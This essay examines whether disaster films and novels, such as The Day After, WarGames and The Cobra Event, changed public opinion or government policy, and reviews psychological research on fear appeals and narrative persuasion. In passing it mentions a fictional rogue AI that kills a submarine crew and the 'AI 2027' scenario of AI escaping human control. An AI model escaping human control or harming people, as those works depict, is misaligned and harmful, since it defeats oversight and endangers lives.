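The march took place 17 months before the broadcast, and the Senate vote 20 days before it. *Newsweek* wrote that the defeat had left the campaign without a rallying point and that the film would give it a badly needed boost. No later freeze demonstration was nearly as large as the New York march.

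In Kingdon's terms, the freeze had a recognized problem and a ready proposal, but the politics were unfavorable because Republicans held the Senate and the president opposed the idea. The film drew more attention to a problem that was already widely recognized. It might have mattered more in the summer of 1982, when the House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. ABC had first scheduled the film for May 1983, the month the House passed a freeze resolution, but delayed it while the special effects team worked on the mushroom clouds.

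This makes the film's small effect on policy more informative. Birkland found that real disasters help groups that are organized to use them, and few groups have prepared for an event as thoroughly as the freeze campaign prepared for this one. The campaign knew the date months ahead and had a simple demand that most of the public supported, and the film drew the largest audience of any television film up to then. Unlike the oil companies in Alaska, the campaign's opponents also knew the date in advance. The film did not restart the movement's growth, though it may have slowed its decline, since nobody knows how many people would have stayed active without it.

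### Two readings

Overpeck accepts that the film had little effect on opinion but thinks this is partly beside the point. He argues that it got many ordinary people to debate nuclear policy, march, join groups and question former cabinet members on live television, so he refuses to call it a pseudo-event. Several people in the studio audience had taken notes and asked informed questions, which supports his view. But existing groups did most of the marching and organizing he describes, and he concedes that the film "did not by itself inspire public action". His argument is strongest on the attention the film drew, which was extraordinary for one week.

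David Craig, a former television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California, makes a much larger claim in the title of his book, *Apocalypse Television: How The Day After Helped End the Cold War*. In an interview with the Boston public broadcaster GBH, he agreed that the film caused only a "nominal" shift in public opinion, because most people already favored disarmament. He argued that its real effect was on Reagan, who watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Citing historians, Craig credits the film with reversing the president's rhetoric, tone and policy.

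Overpeck and Craig therefore agree about the public and differ about the president. Craig also holds that Reagan had never shared his military's belief that a nuclear war was winnable, which makes the change seem less of a reversal. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan told reporters that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". He went ahead with the missiles in Europe, and Overpeck sees no immediate effect on his foreign policy. If the film helped to end the Cold War, the 100 million people who watched it on ABC played almost no part in that.

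### Testament, Amerika and A House of Dynamite

Lynne Littman's *Testament*, a film on a similar subject made for public television, reached movie theaters in late 1983. It follows a small California town whose people die slowly of radiation after bombs fall elsewhere. Unlike *The Day After*, it did not draw a huge audience on a single night or gain publicity from a dispute with the White House, and histories of the freeze barely mention it.

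In February 1987 ABC aired *Amerika*, a miniseries about a United States under Soviet occupation. Stoddard produced it partly to look balanced after *The Day After*, and took the idea from Ben Stein, a former speechwriter for President Nixon. The occupying troops travel under a United Nations flag, which dismayed the UN's secretary-general, and critics feared that the series would turn Americans against the UN. Adams surveyed viewers again. Before the series, 49 percent of his sample thought that the UN was doing a good job, and afterward 50 percent of those he questioned a second time thought so. *Amerika*, which alarmed liberals, thus had as little effect on the opinion it seemed likely to change as *The Day After*, which had alarmed conservatives.

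Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, which Netflix released in October 2025, drew a different kind of government response. In the film, radar detects a single missile of unknown origin heading for Chicago, and officials have less than twenty minutes to respond. The military fires two interceptors, and both fail. The secretary of defense learns that the odds of success were 61 percent and calls it a coin toss. The film ends before the president decides whether to retaliate and before viewers learn whether the warhead explodes.

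Bloomberg then reported on an internal memo of 16 October from the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the Pentagon's real interceptors. Agency staff had written it to prepare their leaders for questions about the film. They accepted that the failure made good drama, but claimed that the real system had hit its target in every test for more than a decade. Noah Oppenheim, the screenwriter, publicly disagreed. Independent specialists pointed out that only a little over half of all intercept tests since 1999 had succeeded, even though the testers controlled the conditions.

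This is the sort of argument that Hopkins had told conservatives to avoid in 1983. By disputing a number in the script, the agency gave reporters a reason to print the system's test record, which most viewers would never have looked up. Part of the film's warning no longer depended on the plot, because anyone could check it. The dispute drew attention mostly from people who already followed missile defense, but the administration went on with its plans for Golden Dome, a much larger missile shield that President Trump had promoted since the start of the year.

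## Films and novels that reached heads of government

Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* 41 days before ABC broadcast it. A film that reaches a president can change policy without a mass movement or a shift in the polls, because the president can order a study or sign a directive. Journalists and officials have told such stories about several American presidents. In the fullest version, a president sees a film or reads a novel and asks an official whether it could really happen. The official takes the question to specialists who have known the answer for years, and a new policy follows.

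Surveys can't test whether a film or novel influenced a head of government, so historians depend on diaries, schedules, memos and the memories of people who were present. These sources support some cases much better than others.

| President and work | Seen or read | Who answered | What came next | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, *The Day After* | 10 October 1983 | No question on record | A treaty on missiles in December 1987, which some writers credit to the film | The United States left it in 2019 |
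| Reagan, *WarGames* | 4 June 1983 | The head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A directive on computer security, September 1984 | Congress cut it back in an act of 1987 |
| Clinton, *The Cobra Event* | By April 1998 | Scientists and cabinet members | Money for a stockpile of drugs, October 1998 | The stockpile still exists |
| Bush, *State of Fear* | By early 2005 | The novelist | No new policy | |
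| Biden, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | Between July and October 2023 | No question on record | An executive order on AI, October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

### The Day After at Camp David

Reagan watched a tape of ABC's *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983. He wrote in his diary that day that the film was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Writers who think it changed his policy usually quote the second phrase. But a few lines later he concluded that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent", which was already his policy, and see that there was never a nuclear war.

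On 18 November 1983, two days before *The Day After* aired, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He planned to have George Shultz, the secretary of state, tell viewers that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". On the night of the broadcast he watched Errol Flynn in *The Adventures of Robin Hood*, according to Gizmodo.

The same diary entry records two other things that probably influenced his later policy more. Reagan and Shultz had discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. He also attended a briefing on the government's complete plan for a nuclear attack, which he called "most sobering". The military chiefs had spent two years on the plan, which he had requested in October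 1981, long before ABC's film was ready.

Reagan wrote in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film, and he called officials who thought such a war winnable crazy. The film may have made the briefing more vivid for him. But he saw both within six weeks, with a NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials in between, so nobody can tell which of the three affected him most.

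It is harder to defend the larger claim that *The Day After* led to the December 1987 treaty, in which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev abolished both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had proposed giving up these missiles in November 1981, two years before he saw the film, and the talks succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power. David Craig's argument that the film changed the president's tone is more plausible, since Reagan did speak more gently to Moscow from January 1984, but the diary entry about Soviet paranoia offers a simpler explanation for the change.

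Enthusiasts also cite a telegram in which Reagan supposedly told Nicholas Meyer, the director of *The Day After*, that his film had played a part in the agreement. Meyer later called the telegram a myth and said the words came from a friend's letter. People still claim that the film influenced policy, despite his denial and Reagan's diary. The fan site All The Tropes, in *The Day After/Awesome*, credits the film with a "major role" in world nuclear policy and cites the diary entry of 10 October as evidence, including the line about a deterrent.

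### WarGames and the computer directive

The evidence for *WarGames* is much better. In the film, a teenager searching for computer games by telephone gets into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war. It opened on 3 June 1983. Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening, according to *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official record of his days.

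*WarGames* reached Reagan so quickly because Lawrence Lasker, one of its two screenwriters, was a family friend. As a boy, Lasker had served hors d'oeuvres to the Reagans at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway shortly before the film opened and calling her office the next day to arrange a screening.

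In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a White House meeting the following Wednesday about missiles and arms talks. Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he retold the plot while some members of Congress hid their smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

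Vessey had taken the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA broke into other countries' communications, so its staff had a good idea of how exposed American computers were. Sixteen years earlier, in April 1967, Willis Ware had given the same warning in a paper on the risks of letting many people use one machine over a network. Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, argued that anyone with the skill to get into one part of the machine could get into the rest. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the military research network that grew into the internet, begged his superior not to burden the project with a security requirement.

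Ware also advised Lasker and his cowriter, Walter Parkes, when they doubted their plot. He told them that the NORAD computer was supposed to be closed to outside callers, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open. Ware had served on government boards for years without getting his warning to the president, who eventually received it through a Hollywood film.

Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to a series of memos, studies and meetings that ended in a directive fifteen months later. A declassified draft from partway through that process, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), was forwarded by a CIA official on 7 September 1983. The official wrote that a National Security Council staff member had assembled a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications.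 The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question, and worked from an NSA draft. The official noted that the draft now covered computers as well, which greatly widened its scope, and that the role it gave the NSA was controversial.

He did not mention the film, but officials revising a security directive would be unlikely to cite one. A stronger reason to doubt the film's influence is that the NSA had its own motives for wanting the change. In a memo quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy organization EPIC, a senior NSA official wrote that the agency "engineered" the directive. In Kingdon's terms, the NSA was a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready, and the president's curiosity helped to open a policy window.

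Actual break-ins helped too. That summer the FBI traced intrusions into dozens of computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to a group of young men in Milwaukee. One of them, aged 17, testified before a House subcommittee in September. The intrusions did little damage, but by the time the NSA's draft was circulating, they had given officials a real example of what the film had shown.

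Reagan signed the directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government systems that handled classified or other sensitive information. It also committed the government to helping private companies protect their own sensitive systems. The following June a federal auditor testified that this broadly matched what a House subcommittee had recommended, according to GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985).

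Other members of Congress disliked having a secret military agency oversee civilian computers, and their objections grew when Reagan's national security adviser issued a second directive that extended the NSA's reach beyond the government. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the effort to reverse this. Administration officials resisted, and a draft reply that the CIA circulated for comment opposed an earlier bill because it "overturns NSDD-145". The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on 8 January 1988, gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body, responsibility for standards on sensitive federal systems, while the NSA kept responsibility for classified ones. In 1990 a new White House directive replaced NSDD-145.

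By then senior officials had lost interest. Kaplan recounts that when real intrusions revived the subject in the mid-1990s, the people in charge had forgotten the directive or never heard of it.

The film also influenced Congress. Lawmakers watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on computer crime, and the first federal anti-hacking provisions passed in 1984, followed by the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. New America, in *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), also attributes the anti-hacking law to the president's screening. That link is doubtful, because legislators could show clips from a popular film and had reason to hold hearings after the Milwaukee case, whether or not Reagan had seen the film.

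### The Cobra Event and the drug stockpile

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* came out on 21 October 1997. In it, a deranged scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus that combines features of smallpox and the common cold. Its victims chew off their own lips and fingers before they die. Bill Clinton read the novel within a few months. In April 1998 he met a group of scientists and cabinet members to discuss biological terrorism, and he was impressed enough to ask the experts to brief senior officials at the defense and health departments, according to Time.

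The military had stocks of antibiotics for its troops, but civilians had none. Some officials told the *Washington Post* in May that they were surprised by how fast the president and his staff had moved to fix this. On 21 October 1998, exactly a year after the novel appeared, Clinton signed a budget that included about $51 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stockpile drugs and vaccines.

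Critics objected that a thriller was shaping policy. *Science-Fiction Policy*, a 1998 column in MIT Technology Review, quoted experts on Preston's virus. C. J. Peters of the CDC, a leading authority on dangerous viruses, said there was "no way in hell it would work". Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, accused both popular writers and Pentagon specialists of "making a living out of scaring people". The columnist noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried at least nine biological attacks in the early 1990s and failed every time. He also objected to the administration's request for $300 million for a wider program, including vaccine research and training, when tuberculosis, which is treatable, had killed three million people in 1997. Two years later, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* still dated the administration's alarm to when a thriller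 reached the top of the president's reading list.

The stockpile could have been a good idea whatever the experts thought of the virus. Antibiotics would not have worked against Preston's fictional one, but they work against anthrax and plague, which were more likely to be used as weapons. Clinton had used the novel to ask a general question about readiness, and the answer did not depend on the plot. The complaint about tuberculosis is harder to dismiss, because a president who gets his priorities from novels will tend to focus on preventing dramatic deaths rather than common ones.

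In a January 1999 interview, Clinton said that germ warfare kept him awake at night. He cited the novel along with real attacks, including the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Oklahoma City bombing and the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Congress had responded to the Tokyo attack with a 1996 law to train American cities for chemical and biological emergencies. Terrorism was therefore already on the agenda, but the novel seems to have raised the priority of germ warfare and then given officials an easy way to explain the threat. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, opened a 1999 article for a conference on bioterrorism by discussing the book.

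### Michael Crichton's visit

George W. Bush, by contrast, read Michael Crichton's *State of Fear*, published in December 2004. In the novel, environmental extremists secretly engineer natural disasters, including a tsunami, so that the public will take global warming seriously. Crichton used the story to argue that climate science had become alarmism, and he added footnotes, graphs and a long bibliography, much as Carson had listed her sources. One scientist whose Antarctic measurements he used later complained in the *New York Times* that the novel had misused them.

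Fred Barnes, a journalist friendly to Bush, reported in *Rebel-in-Chief* (2006) that the president had read the novel and that his adviser Karl Rove arranged for Crichton to visit the White House. Bush and Crichton talked for about an hour and, in Barnes's words, were "in near-total agreement". The White House did not publicize the meeting, for fear of angering environmentalists.

The book led to no new policy. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions, in 2001, so the book confirmed a position he already held. Reagan had put his question to a general, who asked a specialist, and Clinton had called in scientists, but Bush consulted the book's author, a trained doctor who had never done climate research.

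### Mission: Impossible and the AI order

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed a long executive order on artificial intelligence. Associated Press reporters Boak and O'Brien (2023) described how it came about in *Biden signing new AI order*, and mentioned that the president had relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. In the film's opening minutes a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, told the reporters that even if the president had not been worried about AI beforehand, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

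Reed's remark allows that Biden may already have been concerned, and the rest of the story makes clear that he was. His science advisers and his cabinet had each held two meetings on AI. In June, before the film was in theaters, he told a gathering of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could clone a voice from a three-second recording. The reporters linked those demonstrations to the president's emphasis on labeling and watermarking AI-generated material, but they linked no provision to the film.

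The headlines that followed left most of this out. *Entertainment Weekly* wrote that Biden had signed the order "after watching new Mission: Impossible movie", and the *AV Club* that he "apparently started taking AI seriously" after watching it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected six such headlines and found that none of the articles had any information about the order beyond the AP's. In his account, one outlet reports a colorful detail in context, others repackage it without the context, and people on social media come to remember it as fact. Drezner accepts that fiction can influence policy, and he wrote a book that uses zombies to explain theories of international relations.

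The order required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and gave agencies tasks with deadlines of 90 days to a year. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of the agencies' deadlines had already passed, but the revocation ended the developers' duty to report.

### Checking the anecdotes

Drezner had an easy case because the AP story that started the exaggeration also contained the evidence against it. For older cases, it helps to ask whether work on the resulting document began before the leader saw the film or read the novel, and whether the document dealt with the danger in the story.

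The missile treaty fails the first test. NSDD-145 does better on both. It dealt with what Reagan had asked about, strangers getting into government computers, and the earliest meeting in the CIA official's note came after his question. The NSA had been working on computer security for years and might well have won a similar directive anyway, but probably later and with less attention from the top. The film's influence is hard to see in the directive's content, which gave the NSA roughly what it wanted. *The Cobra Event* falls in between. Newspapers reported the novel's influence within months, so the story is unlikely to be a later embellishment, but the government was already preparing for terrorism.

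The story is well supported, but some retellings exaggerate it. BGR says in *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* that Reagan's question led to a "whirlwind of legislation" and that the directive evolved into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the directive ordered protections for the government's own systems, and the act was a criminal law that Congress wrote separately. Parkes, the film's cowriter, learned only decades later that anyone connected his script with national policy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.

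Witnesses can also understate a film's influence. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, insists that films never changed the president's views on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. He is defending a president he worked for against the charge that Hollywood shaped his thinking. But he also remembers that when the film ended and the room went quiet, Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. Reagan's diary entry for that weekend mentions his horse, the thunderstorms and a barbecue at the Shultzes', but not the film.

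The evidence is also selective. Reagan watched films on most weekends for eight years, and one or two of them have entered histories of policy. On the two nights before *WarGames*, he watched *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who secretly order the killing of criminals they have had to acquit. No one reports that he asked the attorney general whether that could really happen.

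Besides a frightening plot, both successes had people with a solution who worked for the government or were the sort of experts it readily invites. Their proposals were cheap and divided the parties very little. The nuclear freeze campaign also had a proposal, but its leaders were the president's opponents, so his aides were not going to invite them in after a screening at Camp David. The effect of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about AI escaping human control, on officials who read it would likewise depend largely on whom they called next. Inaccurate fiction can also reach leaders this way, as Bush's hour with Crichton shows.

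A policy that rests on one leader's signature is easy to undo. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and the broadest part of NSDD-145 a little over three years. The drug stockpile has lasted, despite the shortages of 2020, because Congress kept paying for it. Its first emergency shipment went to New York on 11 September 2001. A few weeks later somebody mailed anthrax spores to newsrooms and senators, killing five people. After that, the stockpile's budget could be justified by a real attack instead of a novel.

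## Why fictional harms seldom lead people to act

After watching *WarGames*, Reagan could ask a general whether it might really happen. Most people frightened by a film have no such access and nothing they can sign to address the danger. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested when frightening messages and absorbing stories change what people think and do. Nearly all of these experiments concern individual habits, such as brushing teeth or using condoms, so their findings can only be extrapolated to political movements.

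### Frightening students about their teeth

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on 200 high school students in Connecticut. They prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same facts about decay and the same advice. The strongest version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate one described the same dangers factually, and the mildest rarely mentioned them. A control group heard none of the three. The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

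Students who heard the strongest version of the lecture rated it as more interesting, but they also disliked it most. A week later, a net 8 percent of them had moved toward following the advice, compared with 22 percent of those who heard the moderate version and 36 percent of those who heard the mildest. According to William Allen's summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, students who heard the mildest version were also best at resisting an argument against the lecture's main point. Janis and Feshbach concluded that the strongest version had aroused more fear than its advice could relieve, so students played down the threat.

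Other researchers soon got different results. In *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Boster and Mongeau describe some experiments in which more fear led to more compliance and others that found the reverse. In a widely quoted study described in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with a very frightening message than with a moderately frightening one.

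Leventhal's work is now better known for a practical detail of a 1965 experiment, in which he and two colleagues gave some students a campus map with the health center marked on it and asked them to plan when they would go. About 28 percent of them got the shot, compared with about 3 percent of those who had read a frightening message without the map. Yale seniors presumably knew where the health center was, but the map turned a vague intention into a specific plan. The telephone line that ABC declined to advertise around *The Day After* might have done the same for the film's viewers.

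### Threat and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain the contradictory results on fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by showing a threat, with a single model. According to its abstract, *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* explains why these messages fail as well as why they work. In her account, the outcome depends on two judgments that people make in order.

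People first judge how severe a harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If they think it trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials recommended tests in 80 million households. The tests were cheap and easy, but few people responded, because most assumed their own homes were safe.

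If the threat does seem serious, people judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy some, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen will instead try to reduce the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the message is manipulative, which she calls fear control. The switch comes at a "critical point", where the threat begins to outweigh the person's confidence in the remedy. In this model, raising the threat without raising efficacy eventually makes a message less persuasive.

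Witte places fallout from nuclear weapons and reactor accidents among hazards that people see as high in threat and low in efficacy, so films such as *Threads* should produce mostly fear control. She also cites a poll taken near two French nuclear plants after the Chernobyl disaster. In it, 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

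The model fits political action less well than it fits sunscreen use. Witte lists "angry protests", along with denial and avoidance, among the defensive reactions she expects from people living beside a reactor. Protest may well be a distraction for a health educator who wants residents to learn an evacuation route, but it is the action an antinuclear group wants. A reaction that counts as failure in Witte's terms may therefore help a movement, provided that people direct their anger at a target.

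Researchers have found more support for the efficacy half of Witte's model than for the fear half. In *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), a test during the COVID-19 pandemic, fear and confidence in one's own ability both predicted the intention to take precautions, and intention predicted later behavior. People with less confidence were more defensive, as the model predicts. More frightened people were no more defensive than others, and on some measures they were less defensive.

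### What 248 samples show

The largest summary of this research is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments on 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a group differ. If half of the comparison group intended to follow the advice, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 61 percent among people who saw the message. Messages that assured people that the action would work, or that they could carry it out, had an effect of 0.43, which would raise the share to about 67 percent. Messages without such assurance had an effect of 0.21, which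 would raise it to about 58 percent.

Threats presented without a remedy had a smaller average effect than those with one, but the effect was still positive. This contradicts the strong form of the efficacy theory, in which such threats backfire. The comparison is imperfect because researchers had seldom randomly assigned participants to messages with and without a remedy. Other reviewers are more skeptical, and Tannenbaum and colleagues cite one earlier meta-analysis that reported negative effects.

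In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, frightening messages raised it by a full standard deviation but changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by only 0.30 standard deviations. High and moderate levels of fear had about the same effect in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. Messages reliably changed behavior when they stressed both how severe a harm would be and that it could happen to the audience, but not when they stressed severity alone. A film about nuclear war makes the severity obvious but usually gives viewers little information about how likely the war is.

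The samples were also unlike a national television audience. More than half consisted of university students, and 202 of the 248 concerned health. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect of 0.24 was so uncertain that the true figure could be close to zero. Researchers measured about four in five samples on the same day as the message. In the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, the effect showed no sign of fading, which is some evidence against the view that fear appeals always wear off.

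### Getting lost in a story

A health leaflet presents an argument that readers can dispute, whereas a novel shows them events. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that stories persuade through narrative transportation, a state of absorption in which readers picture the scene, feel for the characters and lose track of their surroundings. In their account, absorbed readers would argue less with what the story implies. The story may also feel somewhat like their own experience, and they may adopt the views of characters they like.

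In one study, 97 people read "Murder at the Mall", a story the researchers had adapted from a nonfiction bestseller. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl named Katie to death while she is shopping with her college-age sibling. Readers rated 15 statements about how absorbed they were, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. They also answered questions about beliefs the story implied, such as how common this kind of violence is. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story and the better they liked its sympathetic characters.

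In a second experiment, 69 readers looked for false notes in the story, and the most absorbed found the fewest. A third, with 274 people, repeated the main result. But people who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping, the same self-selection problem that affects surveys of film audiences. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore gave 258 people different instructions for reading a story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice. Some had to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader, which kept them from becoming absorbed. Their beliefs matched the story less, so absorption seems to have caused at least part of the effect.

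Whether the researchers labeled a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, which suggests that viewers do not automatically discount a disaster because a writer invented it. But in the experiments no one disputed the story afterward, as defenders of a policy can after a film. The story about Katie also shows how a vivid case can mislead, since one murder is no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

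*Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) lists several experiments in which fiction changed people's beliefs about the real world. Green and Brock describe one in which readers became more willing to accept false claims in a story, such as that mental illness is contagious.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled this research in 2016 and found that stories moved beliefs, attitudes and intentions by roughly a third of a standard deviation, about as much as fear appeals do. They had only five samples for behavior, compared with 37 for beliefs and 40 for attitudes. A 2015 meta-analysis of health stories by Fuyuan Shen and colleagues found a much smaller effect, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and only for audio and video. Green and Appel (2024) describe people as changed by a story "at least temporarily". Most of the experiments end within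 the hour, so they don't measure whether the change lasts.

### Effects that grow with delay

The effect of a persuasive message usually fades, but sometimes it grows, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The first well-known example comes from the Second World War, when researchers working for the US Army showed soldiers *The Battle of Britain*, a documentary made to build support for the war. On some questions, soldiers who answered nine weeks later had moved further toward the film's view than soldiers who answered after five days. The usual explanation is that people forget where they heard a claim, along with their reasons to distrust the source, before they forget the claim itself.

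In a 2007 experiment with 81 people, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter tested whether fiction becomes more persuasive over time. Some people read a story that contained true and false statements about real-world topics, and others read a control story. The false statements persuaded readers immediately, and persuaded them more after two weeks. Readers were also less sure of their beliefs right after reading, but their certainty had returned by the second test. Appel and Richter concluded that readers had absorbed the claims into their general knowledge. The usual explanation is that readers forget their initial distrust of fiction. It fits Green and Brock's results less well because it requires readers to have distrusted fiction in the first place.

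The experiment was small, and it measured belief in particular statements, not worry. The alarm that climate films arouse mostly fades. If a sleeper effect follows a disaster film, it probably affects what people think such a disaster would look like. Someone who saw *The China Syndrome* might forget being frightened but still believe, wrongly, that a melting core must burn its way out of the plant.

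### Invented victims

Real disasters have victims with names, and people often give more to help one named person than to help thousands described by statistics. This is the identifiable victim effect, which the economist Thomas Schelling anticipated in 1968. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested it in 2007 by paying people five dollars to fill in a survey and then asking them to donate to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14 and those who read both gave $1.43.

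The tendency to respond more strongly to an identified victim than to statistics is well known but weak. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no difference.

Very few studies compare responses to invented and real victims. Sympathy probably carries over to invented ones, since Green and Brock's readers felt as warmly toward a story's characters when it was labeled fiction as when it was labeled fact. But the donors in 2007 believed that their money would reach Rokia, while viewers of *Threads* know they can't send anything to Ruth. To act on their feelings for her, they have to transfer them to unnamed people who may die in a future war. If the identifiable victim effect is real, sympathy is weakest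 for such statistical victims.

Real victims and their families, unlike invented ones, can also ask for something specific. American legislators have named laws after murdered children. Megan Kanka's parents, for example, campaigned for Megan's Law of 1996, which requires the authorities to tell communities about convicted sex offenders living nearby.

### Writing oneself into the disaster

One way to avoid the problem of distant victims is to make the reader the victim. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website on which people write a story about how a future event would disrupt their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. An AI system then writes a personalized opening, predicts how the event would affect them and drafts a plot in the background. As participants write, the system suggests short continuations, and they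 accepted about one in six.

The researchers ran two randomized experiments on paid volunteers from the survey site Prolific, with quotas to match the US population by age, sex and party. The first, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted payments and navigation. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same general topic, and another used the website to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

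| Effect of writing the personal scenario, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

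The risks came to feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed far more on satellites than on science funding. An effect of 0.54 would turn an even split into about 71 percent to 29. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions on science funding because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In that experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes somewhat, while those who knew more barely changed. Most viewers of *The Day After* had also made up their minds beforehand.

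The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the researchers asked different questions in the second. One of its two attitude questions about science funding was how much people had personally benefited from American science, and a story about a delayed appointment gives them little reason to change that answer. The comparison story in that experiment was also hopeful, about a girl cured of cancer. The gap between writing and reading could therefore come from the different plots as much as from the personal details.

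The participants' comments show how the method can fail. The 14-month wait helped some imagine the consequences, but others found it implausible. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." About one in eight of those who criticized the science exercise had become absorbed in their own predicament and thought less about funding as a policy. Similarly, research on news coverage suggests that reports about individual cases may do little to change how people see the system behind them.

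The satellite questions came closest to measuring political action. People who had written the scenario were 0.41 standard deviations more likely than readers to say they would vote against a candidate who had cut satellite security funding. But they said so minutes after finishing, and nobody checked how long the intention lasted or whether it changed a vote. Each participant also imagined a different disaster in private, so even if millions of people used the website, they would have no common event to discuss, and there would be no date on which Congress learned of it.

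### Joining a movement

Most fear-appeal experiments study habits such as toothbrushing, where one person's effort clearly makes a difference. In politics, one more marcher hardly changes the odds of an arms treaty, so people need collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together. Schofield and Pavelchak found that after watching *The Day After*, viewers had less faith that anything they did would help prevent a war.

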